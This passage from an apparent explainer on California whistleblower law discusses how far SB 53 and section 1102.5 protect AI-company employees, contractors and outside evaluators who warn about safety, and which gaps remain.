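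Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. Employees may be able to supply the missing information. Section 1102.5 protects them if they give information about a suspected violation to a public body conducting an investigation, whether or not they work on safety.

Four non-profit groups have brought a separate case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a California court to intervene on the grounds that the companies' systems are already causing harm and the companies have no realistic plan to prevent more. Neither suit was brought by an employee over retaliation.

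### Lawful decisions, contractors and private evaluators

California law would still give little help to an employee who complained, as Leike did, that OpenAI was denying their team enough computing power. Giving researchers too few chips breaks no law, and the shortage would be hard to link to a specific danger. An employee could more easily report the hurried testing of GPT-4o today, but only if OpenAI had skipped something its published framework required.

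It is reasonable to limit which warnings the law protects, because courts are poorly placed to decide how many chips a safety team needs, and a company should be able to dismiss an employee for poor work even if that employee has also criticised its strategy. But California could protect more warnings without covering every disagreement. LawAI points out that New York's general whistleblower law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law, and that significant harm to one person can qualify.

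Protection from retaliation doesn't ensure that anyone will act on a warning. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a developer has broken no law. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change what they do.

Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers contractors, whom AI developers often hire to test models for safety, including by trying to make the models misbehave. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee, but she would have to risk the job before finding out.

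SB 53 does not protect evaluators if a developer cuts off their access after an unwelcome finding. The federal bill would not protect employees who confide in evaluators, since it covers only reports made inside the company or to the government. Lawmakers have some reason for caution, because a private group is not accountable to the public as an attorney general is, and a general right to send it model designs could expose trade secrets. A narrower rule could protect employees who speak to evaluators that the developer has invited in and bound to secrecy.
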